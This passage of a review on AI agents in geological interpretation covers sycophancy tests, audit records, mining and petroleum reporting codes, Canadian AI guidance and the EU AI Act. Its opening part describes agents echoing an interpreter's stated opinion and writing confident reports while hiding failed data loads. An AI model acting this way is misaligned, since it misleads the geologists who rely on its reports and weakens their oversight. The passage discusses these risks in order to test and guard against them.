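Another risk is sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with an opinion because the user has stated it. An interpreter might write, "I think this is a thrust. Can you check?" and receive a well-argued case for a thrust. The agent would then strengthen the interpreter's confirmation bias while appearing to give a second opinion. It could do this after a single sentence from the interpreter, whereas a neural network would first have to be trained on the interpreter's picks.

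The tests of GeoDecider and GeoLog-Agent can't detect sycophancy, because the software receives data and instructions but no opinion from a user. A developer could test for it by running the agent on the same interval three times: once with no opinion, once with a note that the user suspects sandstone and once with a note that the user suspects shale. If the label changes to match the note, the agent is repeating the user's opinion. Until someone has run such a test, interpreters should ask the agent for its answer before giving their own.

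An agent can also fail to report errors. If a density log fails to load, the agent may continue with the remaining logs and write an equally confident report. MineTRACE's chat assistant, described in the previous section, did worst on questions about how much local data it had. Preprocessing can also hide missing data. GeoDecider's software fills in missing values using statistics from the training wells, so the language model could cite an estimate as a measurement unless the evidence marks the filled-in values.

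Ordinary software can guard against this better than the language model can. It can list the files that loaded, the commands that failed and the values it filled in, and attach the list to every report. The geologist then doesn't have to rely on the agent to mention the problem.

### Where agents already help

Dou and colleagues warn that agents "inherit, rather than solve, every limitation of the underlying task models". If an agent runs a fault-detection network on a survey unlike the network's training data, the network will still miss faults, and the agent may write a convincing report about the ones it found. The warning is a little too strong, because GeoDecider improved the labels of several different classifiers by comparing them with other evidence. An agent with only one source of evidence is much less likely to detect a mistake.

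Agents can also produce rival interpretations each time they run. Tao and colleagues found that combining GeoDecider's three versions worked better than using any one alone. But all three come from the same language model and the same evidence, so they aren't independent. They also choose from a fixed list of rock classes and can't suggest one the developers left out. A geologist would learn more from the three versions than from the merged result alone.

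GeoDecider saves those versions, along with the tool outputs, the conflicts between versions and the final changes. A reviewer can use this record to trace where a label came from, which is often impossible with a conventional network. The record is useful even if the agent's written reasons don't reflect how it chose the label, because it shows which data the agent had and what each tool returned.

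Companies are also interested in agents, but that doesn't show that the agents' interpretations are right. Tao and colleagues developed GeoDecider with a national oil company and can't publish the company's logs, well locations or production results, so the scores on public wells are the only published evidence of how well GeoDecider works.

Dou and colleagues think agents are, for now, mainly useful for running workflows and recording what was done, while people oversee the interpretation. Interpreters spend much of their time moving data between programs, matching file formats and repeating steps after an earlier choice changes. In a study like Michie and colleagues' work on the Vette fault, an agent could run the later calculations for every set of picks and put the stability maps side by side, and the geologist would decide which version to believe.

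## Who answers for the interpretation: professional rules, law and audit records

A language-model agent can't take responsibility for a report it drafts on a mineral deposit. In mining, petroleum and public-safety work, rules make particular people answerable for geological conclusions. Many of these rules were written before the AI tools they now have to cover.

### The named person in mining and petroleum reports

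Investors can't inspect an ore body themselves, so stock exchanges require mining companies to base their public reports on the work of an identifiable professional. In Australia and New Zealand, companies follow the JORC Code, written by the Joint Ore Reserves Committee, which calls this professional a Competent Person. Under the current edition, JORC (2012), a Competent Person must belong to a professional body that can suspend or expel its members, and must have at least five years' experience relevant to the type of deposit and the task. The company must name this person and get their written consent to the way it presents their findings.

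The JORC Code governs reporting and leaves the choice of estimation method to the Competent Person, so "JORC compliant" doesn't mean that an estimate is accurate. The Code's checklist requires the Competent Person to discuss each item or explain why they left it out. For a mineral resource estimate, the items include the software and its parameters, the checks on the result, and the effect of alternative interpretations. Although the Code doesn't mention AI, a company that used a neural network to draw the edge of an ore body would have to describe it. But the company could arguably satisfy the software item with a product name and a list of settings, without disclosing anything about the training data.

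The committee has been revising the Code since 2020. A webinar presentation on the latest redraft, JORC (2025), doesn't mention AI either, but two of the changes matter for AI tools. According to *Latest updates to the next version of the JORC Code* (2025), by the law firm Allens, Competent Persons may use a specialist's work if they have a reasonable basis, and the committee has confirmed that they shouldn't accept it blindly. The same principle could sensibly apply to a network's output, though Competent Persons can't question most networks about their reasoning as they could a specialist. The redraft also covers comparing resource estimates with earlier ones and with what a mine produced, which would help show whose estimates prove accurate.

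In March 2026, the committee was still finalising the new JORC Code, with a stock-exchange consultation and a transition period to follow (JORC, 2026). Companies were still using the 2012 edition that July, when Austral Gold (2026) reported on a Chilean mine under both that edition and Canada's equivalent, National Instrument 43-101.

Canada introduced NI 43-101 in 2001, after the mining company Bre-X collapsed because someone had added gold to its drill samples. The named professional under NI 43-101 is the Qualified Person, an engineer or geoscientist with at least five years' relevant experience. Companies must disclose whether a Qualified Person verified the data, how, and what limited the check. Qualified Persons can rely on other experts for matters such as law and tax, but they can't disclaim responsibility for the geology in their part of a technical report, including any that came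 from a neural network.

NI 43-101, Canada's mining disclosure standard, has no specific rule on AI and has changed little since 2011, according to the law firm Goodmans' *Modernizing NI 43-101*. Securities regulators proposed an overhaul in June 2025. The proposal would require a Qualified Person to prepare or approve the information behind all written technical disclosure, even for minor projects, according to Blakes' *CSA Proposes Amendments to Modernize and Streamline Canada's Mining Disclosure Standards*. A timeline from MMSA (2025), a US mining society, puts the final text in 2026 or 2027.

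When these rules were new, Hanna (2000) argued in *Computer-Based Resource Estimation in Accordance with the 1999 JORC Code* that a Competent Person needs experience with the software's algorithms as well as the geology. Few geologists could meet that standard for a neural network with millions of weights.

US petroleum rules are more specific about methods. The Securities and Exchange Commission lets companies report oil and gas reserves as "proved" only if recovery is reasonably certain. For probabilistic estimates, this means at least a 90% chance of recovering the reported amount or more. Any technology a company relies on, including computational methods, must have given consistent, repeatable results in field tests in the same rock formation or a comparable one. This is in effect a test for domain shift. A fault-detection network that had worked only in the North Sea would not qualify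 for a field off Australia unless the company could show the formations were comparable.

The US rules require a company to describe the qualifications of the person who oversaw its estimates, but not to name that person. Australia's exchange requires the company to name a petroleum evaluator, who must consent to the report much as a Competent Person does.

### What a geoscientist must check before signing

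In Canada, provincial and territorial bodies license geoscientists and can discipline them. Several have issued guidance on AI, including Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024), APEGA's *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) in Alberta, and PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) in Newfoundland and Labrador. Geoscientists Canada, the national organisation, offers advice in *Insights into the Usage of AI Tools for Professional Geoscientists* (2025), but this sets no legal standard.

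| Body | Check | Document | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers and Geoscientists BC | Run test cases; get an independent review of high-risk work | Tool and version, test inputs and outputs; keep records for at least 10 years | No explicit rule on AI; consider telling the client about risks |
| APEGA | Confirm that results are accurate and appropriate, as with any software | Authenticate and validate the finished work under the existing standard | No specific rule on AI |
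| PEGNL | Test on problems with known answers; vary the inputs; verify outputs independently | Tool and version, its role, validation steps and sources | AI use that materially influences the work |
| Geoscientists Canada | Reach the results, or some of them, by another method | Potential risks, including bias and poor repeatability | Responsible geoscientist, assumptions, methods and limitations |

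All four hold the professional responsible for the result. PEGNL adds that members can't blame the software in disciplinary proceedings.

Canadian regulators differ on AI tools that nobody can fully explain. Engineers and Geoscientists BC advises professionals not to rely on AI for projects with safety or environmental risks unless they understand the reasoning behind its output. Taken literally, this advice would rule out using most neural networks to choose a carbon dioxide storage site, even one that had outperformed experts in every test. PEGNL accepts that full verification may be impractical for tools such as language models, and expects closer human review instead. This is more workable, but reviewers need an independent way to spot errors.

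Some of these checks are hard to carry out in geoscience. PEGNL wants professionals to ensure that a tool's data are complete, representative and free from material bias, a standard that records of mineral deposits rarely meet. Testing a tool against known answers is difficult for fault networks because most problems with known answers are synthetic. A neural network trained on the signer's own picks wouldn't count as a second method, because it would share the signer's errors.

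Checking a sample of the results also takes more work than a signer might expect. Suppose a network misplaces 5% of the faults it draws. If a geologist checks 20 of them at random, the chance of finding at least one misplaced fault is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

The geologist would have to check 59 faults to raise that chance to 95%. The calculation also assumes that the geologist recognises every misplaced fault, which is unlikely where the image is blurred.

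Engineers and Geoscientists BC also warns that tools that keep learning may need validation each time someone uses them. In interactive fault-picking, the network changes whenever the interpreter corrects it, so a test run before those corrections may not apply to the version that produced the final map.

### Which tools the EU AI Act would cover

Licensing bodies regulate their members, but the company that built the tool may have no licensed geoscientists. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on developers as well as on the organisations that use their systems. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to:

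- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Meeting these requirements takes much more than a signature, but Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch.

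A system can be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as some machinery does. It can also be high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. Courts haven't yet settled how that list applies to geoscience, so these classifications follow the Act's wording.

A seismic interpretation tool is very unlikely to count. Annex III doesn't mention geological interpretation, and software that marks faults for an expert to review doesn't control anything. This holds even if a company later relies on the fault map to decide where to inject carbon dioxide.

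**A gas-storage monitor** could count as high-risk, because Annex III includes safety components used in managing and operating the supply of gas. A monitor that stops injection at a natural-gas store when it detects dangerous pressure probably qualifies, while a program that summarises pressure readings for a monthly report probably doesn't. It is less clear whether a monitor at a carbon dioxide store would qualify, because the store disposes of gas rather than supplying it. The same monitor could therefore be high-risk at one site and not at the other, although a missed leak could endanger people at both.

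Whether Annex III covers a hazard-warning system depends on what happens after the warning. The annex includes AI that dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities, and safety components in managing road traffic. A landslide monitor that automatically closes a road would probably be covered, but an eruption forecast that only informs a panel of scientists probably wouldn't be, even if a missed eruption could kill people. If such a panel sets the alert level by vote, as at Whakaari, there may also be no individual signature on the decision.

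None of these duties applies yet. An amendment to the Act postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). Until then, a developer of a gas-storage monitor can use Article 14 as a design checklist, but a regulator can't enforce it.

### What technical assurance adds

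The Act and the professional guidance don't specify what counts as enough evidence. Technical assurance standards are meant to fill that gap. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and offshore equipment, published a recommended practice called *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (DNV-RP-0671) in 2023. It's voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it.

The DNV practice organises assurance around claims, arguments and evidence. A developer states what the system should achieve, explains why the evidence supports that claim, and supplies the evidence. The assessment covers the whole system, including its users and surrounding software, and continues after the system enters service.

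For a fault network, the claim might be "In this survey, the network finds at least 80% of faults with a throw above 20 metres." The argument might be that it did so in a part of the survey the developer had kept out of training. The evidence would include the test results, a map of the training and test areas, and the score of a simple baseline such as variance. A reviewer can then challenge a specific step. For example, if the map showed test slices beside training slices, the reviewer could reject the argument because of data leakage.

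Certification of an organisation is weaker evidence about a particular tool. PEGNL lists compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 among its minimum verification steps, but that international standard covers how an organisation manages AI. A company could meet it in full and still use a network that puts faults in the wrong place.

### An audit record for one fault

An audit needs a record of what the expert and the tool each contributed. Suppose a company plans a well into a sandstone layer near a fault. The rock west of the fault is 45 metres higher than the rock to the east. The planned well lies in a blurred strip about 200 metres wide, and the fault could pass on either side of it. The geologist fills in all but the last row before drilling:

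| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Data | Survey, third reprocessing; assumed speed of sound above the sandstone, 2,480 metres per second |
| Model | Fault network, version 2.1; trained on synthetic faults and two other surveys, with none of this geologist's picks |
| Expert's view before seeing the output | Fault is east of the well (70% sure), so the well should reach sandstone at 1,240 metres |
| Network's output | Fault is west of the well (score 0.85), which would put the sandstone at 1,285 metres |
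| Change | Fault stays east of the well, but confidence falls to 55% |
| Reason | A faint reflection seems to continue across the network's fault, but the image is poor there |
| Drilling result | Sandstone at 1,284 metres; measured speed, 2,478 metres per second |

The network placed the fault on the correct side of the well, and the geologist was wrong to overrule it. But the output still improved the geologist's judgement, lowering their probability that the fault was east of the well from 0.70 to 0.55. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The fault was not east of the well, so the geologist's score improved from 0.70² = 0.49 to 0.55² = 0.30, where lower is better. A record of the final map alone would show only that the geologist had rejected good advice.

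If nobody had recorded or measured the speed of sound, the result could have fitted the geologist's interpretation too. With the fault east of the well, sound travelling about 3.5% faster than assumed would also put the sandstone at 1,284 metres. The speed measured in the well rules this out.

The company should keep a copy of the network as well as its version number, because retraining can change the network's output. The company can also store a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. A dated copy held by someone outside the project would make it harder to rewrite the geologist's first interpretation after drilling.

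The result from one well is weak evidence about whether a geologist should overrule the network in future. If the company drilled 20 places where its geologists had rejected the network's answer, the geologists might be right in 14. Geologists with no advantage over the network would still do at least that well about 6% of the time. Collecting those 20 results could take years.

The record lists from Engineers and Geoscientists BC and PEGNL would cover the model version and the checks, but not the expert's view before seeing the output or the later drilling result. A company could follow both lists and still be unable to tell whether its experts make the tool's output better or worse. Adding the two missing records would take a few minutes per fault.

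### Whether a signature is real oversight

Critics argue that making a person sign for an AI tool's output can hold them accountable for a system they barely control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the person absorbs the blame when the system fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies call for. Green adds that they can make matters worse by lending legitimacy to faulty tools.

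Green studied government algorithms, but the argument fits much of the evidence from geoscience. An interpreter can't see why a network marked a fault, may make the same errors, and may have little time to check. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) reasonably describes the value of AI as supporting professional judgement, not replacing it, but such general advice doesn't help a signer who can't tell whether the output is wrong.

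Liability gives signers a reason to demand evidence that a tool works. Someone who could lose a licence over a bad map can ask the developer for blind tests and refuse to sign without them. These tests are useful even if the signer doesn't understand the tool's inner workings. Competent Persons already rely on laboratory measurements of metal content that they don't make themselves. The JORC checklist covers quality controls such as blanks, which contain none of the metal, and standards, whose metal content is known. If the laboratory reports gold in a blank, the geologist knows something is wrong without inspecting the equipment.

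A signer could test a fault-detection network in a similar way, by inserting artificial faults into a copy of the real survey or by withholding some wells. Such tests are a good reason to think people can oversee a tool they can't explain. But they work less well for faults than for gold, because an artificial fault may be easier to find than a real one, and there may be few wells to withhold.

Liability is also a weak incentive when errors rarely come to light. Most interpreted faults are never drilled, and a leak from a storage site might appear long after the signer has retired. Suppose a thorough check costs the signer $15,000 and lowers the chance of a serious error from 10% to 2%. Suppose also that an exposed error would cost the signer $200,000. If every error were exposed, the check would save an average of 0.08 × $200,000 = $16,000, slightly more than it costs. If only one error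 in five were exposed, it would save an average of $3,200, and the signer would lose money by doing it.

Signers may also lack the power to insist. Competent Persons can work for the company whose deposit they report on, provided the company discloses this. A developer may refuse to share its training data, and a manager may find someone else to sign. Fear of liability can reduce safety if it leads an expert to reject a tool more accurate than they are. JORC (2025) reports that many respondents to the consultation on the JORC Code worried that new duties would expose Competent Persons to legal risks beyond their expertise.

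The critics are right about rules that only assign responsibility. The reply to them is stronger where rules also specify the evidence a signer must have. PEGNL, for example, requires tests with known answers and traceable records. Developers should share the burden, because they know the most about the training data and can run tests that a signer can't. The EU AI Act will require them to do so for high-risk systems, and APEGA already requires licensed professionals who develop AI products to validate them. But a network that marks faults for a storage site could fall outside both sets of rules if its developers are unlicensed and the Act doesn't class it as high-risk. The geologist who signs the fault map would then have to get the evidence through the purchase contract or decline to use the network.
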